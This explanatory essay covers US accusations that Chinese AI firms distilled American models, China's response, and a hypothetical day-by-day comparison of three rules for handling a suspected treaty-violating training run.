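*Distillation* means training an AI model on the answers of another, usually more capable model. The practice is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing ones. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

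The American government then took up the charge. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department told American diplomats to raise the subject with other governments. On 8 September the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, issued an advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency.

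In the advisory, the agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the distillation but did not direct it. They also acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses. Much of the evidence that others have published came from American companies, which can count suspicious accounts but also compete with the companies they accuse.

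Some members of Congress want to require the government to make such accusations regularly, as their predecessors did with Soviet treaty violations. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require assessments of these campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

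China answered the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations". She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the charge groundless and complained that Washington had made it unilaterally. It offered "constructive and professional discussions" but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

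The ministry had already accused many American companies in July of distilling Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Moscow had also answered Reagan's first report with accusations of its own.

The two governments seem to disagree less about whether Chinese developers distil American models than about whether doing so is wrong. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese industry now uses distillation widely. The findings give each side some support. Researchers openly described training on answers from American models. But in the documents reviewed, the Chinese government encouraged distillation in general and did not instruct companies to distil American models. Distillation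 is also not illegal in itself.

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.ai's August 2026 model, takes a similar view.

The American agencies accused the companies of violating terms of use, which are private contracts, and the Chinese commerce ministry replied that the accusation had no legal basis. A treaty would have given the two governments a common rule to argue about. They have not settled basic terms either. An observer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) expected the two sides to try to agree on what a frontier model was at their first planned talks on AI under Trump.

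The United States can put pressure on Chinese developers without any finding of a violation. It has tightened controls on advanced chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects to need at least twelve months between major releases, up from six, if it loses all access to computing abroad.

### The three rules, day by day

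Suppose the training run begins on day 0 and will end on day 29. On day 10 the accuser's agencies report that 1,000 chips are missing from their declared site, that an undeclared building is drawing about as much power as those chips would use, and that an informant has described a large training run there. The agencies may be wrong. The chips' owner might be using them to run an existing model for customers, and might have moved them without updating the register.

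The table shows what would happen under each set of rules. The deadlines for an explanation and for admitting inspectors come from the draft by Scher and colleagues. The ten days of talks and the rule that the accused cannot veto an inspection are assumptions.

| Day | Parties publish freely | Parties consult first | A third-party body reports first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accuser may publish, wait or stay silent | Accuser sends the accused its complaint and evidence | Accuser sends its evidence to the body, which demands access |
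| 11 | Accused has probably denied any charge | Accused is checking the building | Inspectors enter, if the accused obeys |
| 15 | No duty to explain | Accused must explain | Inspectors are counting chips and checking records |
| 25 | No duty to correct a mistake | Talks end; accuser may publish, with the accused's answer | Body may have a preliminary result |
| 29 | Run ends | Run ends | Run ends, unless the chips have stopped |

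### Publishing freely

If the accuser publishes on day 10, its allies and its own public hear the charge as soon as the accused government does. They learn only what the accuser chooses to release, which may leave out the informant and therefore the best evidence.

Governments that are free to publish quickly do not always do so. American and British officials assessed Kimi K3 in a week because they could test the model themselves. The distillation charge is more like the suspected run because it rested on evidence that outsiders could not examine. The American agencies dated the conduct to late 2024 or earlier, but the White House memo came in April 2026 and the detailed advisory five months later. At that pace, the suspected run would have finished long before the public heard of it.

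A false accusation would be hard to correct. The accused could deny it, but outsiders would learn very little from a denial, since a guilty government could issue the same one as an innocent government. Mao, for example, rejected the distillation charge without having read the details. The accused could also invite foreign experts into the building, but the accuser would not have to send any or withdraw its charge afterwards. The United States kept its mistaken "likely violation" finding on Soviet nuclear tests for six years.

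A real violator could not delay publication, but it could easily outlast the first reaction. It could deny the charge, make a counter-charge and offer talks at some later date, as innocent governments also do, and it would have to keep this up for only 19 days.

### Consulting first, with deadlines and stated evidence

Under the second rule, the accused government hears the charge before anyone else and sees the evidence behind it. Other countries and the public hear nothing until day 25, unless somebody leaks the complaint. They then receive the accusation and the government's answer together, and can judge whether the answer addresses the accusation.

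The five days would help an innocent government most. Companies train most advanced models, so the government might not know what was in the building and could use the time to send officials to find out. It could then correct the register and let the accuser count the chips and check the records. The United States settled its question about unfamiliar Soviet silos in much the same way in the 1970s, but that took almost four years.

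The accuser would also have to state how fast it thought the chips were working, so others could catch a wrong assumption. If the chips actually performed 3 × 10^14 operations per second instead of 4 × 10^14, a 29-day run would total 7.5 × 10^23 operations. That run would still have needed approval, but it would not have broken the ban. American officials made a comparable error about Soviet nuclear tests, and the Soviets could not correct it because the officials kept their formula secret.

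To protect its informant, the accuser might share only the sales records and electricity estimates. A strict rule would then stop it from publishing the evidence it had withheld, and it might be tempted to act without publishing anything.

A real violator could delay publication by 15 of the remaining 19 days, and it could answer on time but evasively. However, it could not stop the accuser from publishing after day 25, and an evasive answer would look worse beside specific evidence. Negotiators could not just copy older deadlines, because a special session on an urgent concern under START could last 30 days, longer than the whole run.

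American contacts with China over distillation are not a fair test of this rule, because China had no deadline to answer and the two governments had no agreed rule for judging its answer. Commerce Department officials raised the subject privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, three months after the White House made its accusation publicly. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to the American official who described the talks to Reuters.

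### Waiting for a third-party body

The third rule resembles the WTO's, under which members may not retaliate on their own judgement. The accuser's officials may still say that the accused is cheating, but the accuser cannot suspend its own obligations or impose penalties until the body reports. The inspectors learn the most and learn it first, followed by the two governments. The public has to wait for a report.

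This is the best rule for an innocent government. Inspectors who had counted the chips, checked the records and interviewed the staff could clear it, and other countries would believe the finding because neither the accuser nor the accused had written it. The inspectors could also reach a mixed finding, for instance that the owner had broken the duty to declare the chips but had not trained a model. An accuser that had already announced a violation would find a mixed finding harder to accept.

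No existing body could do this work at the necessary speed. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that a technical team can report within a week, but that team came from two allied governments and did not have to enter any building in China. It also tested what a finished model could do, which is easier than reconstructing how it was trained.

A real violator would gain the most time under this rule, because the accuser would have to wait for the inspectors while the training run finished. The violator could object to inspectors, argue about which rooms and records they could see, and then dispute their conclusions. More than half of the trade cases that the WTO panel counted in 1999 had taken over 18 months. The inspectors might also report that they could not tell, as the test-ban organisation did about the signals from Lop Nur.

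Negotiators could remove much of this advantage by requiring the chips to stop while inspectors worked. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly prevents a declared medium-sized run from starting until inspectors from both countries approve it. A mistaken pause would cost little. If the chips last five years, two idle weeks take up less than 1 per cent of their working life, or about $240,000 of the $31 million purchase price. The accuser could compensate the owner.

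The pause would also be easier to check than the original accusation, because electricity data are good evidence of whether a building's chips are running but weak evidence of what they are computing. If the building still drew 1.5 megawatts after the body ordered a pause, the accuser could report a second violation by about day 12 and prove it without its informant.
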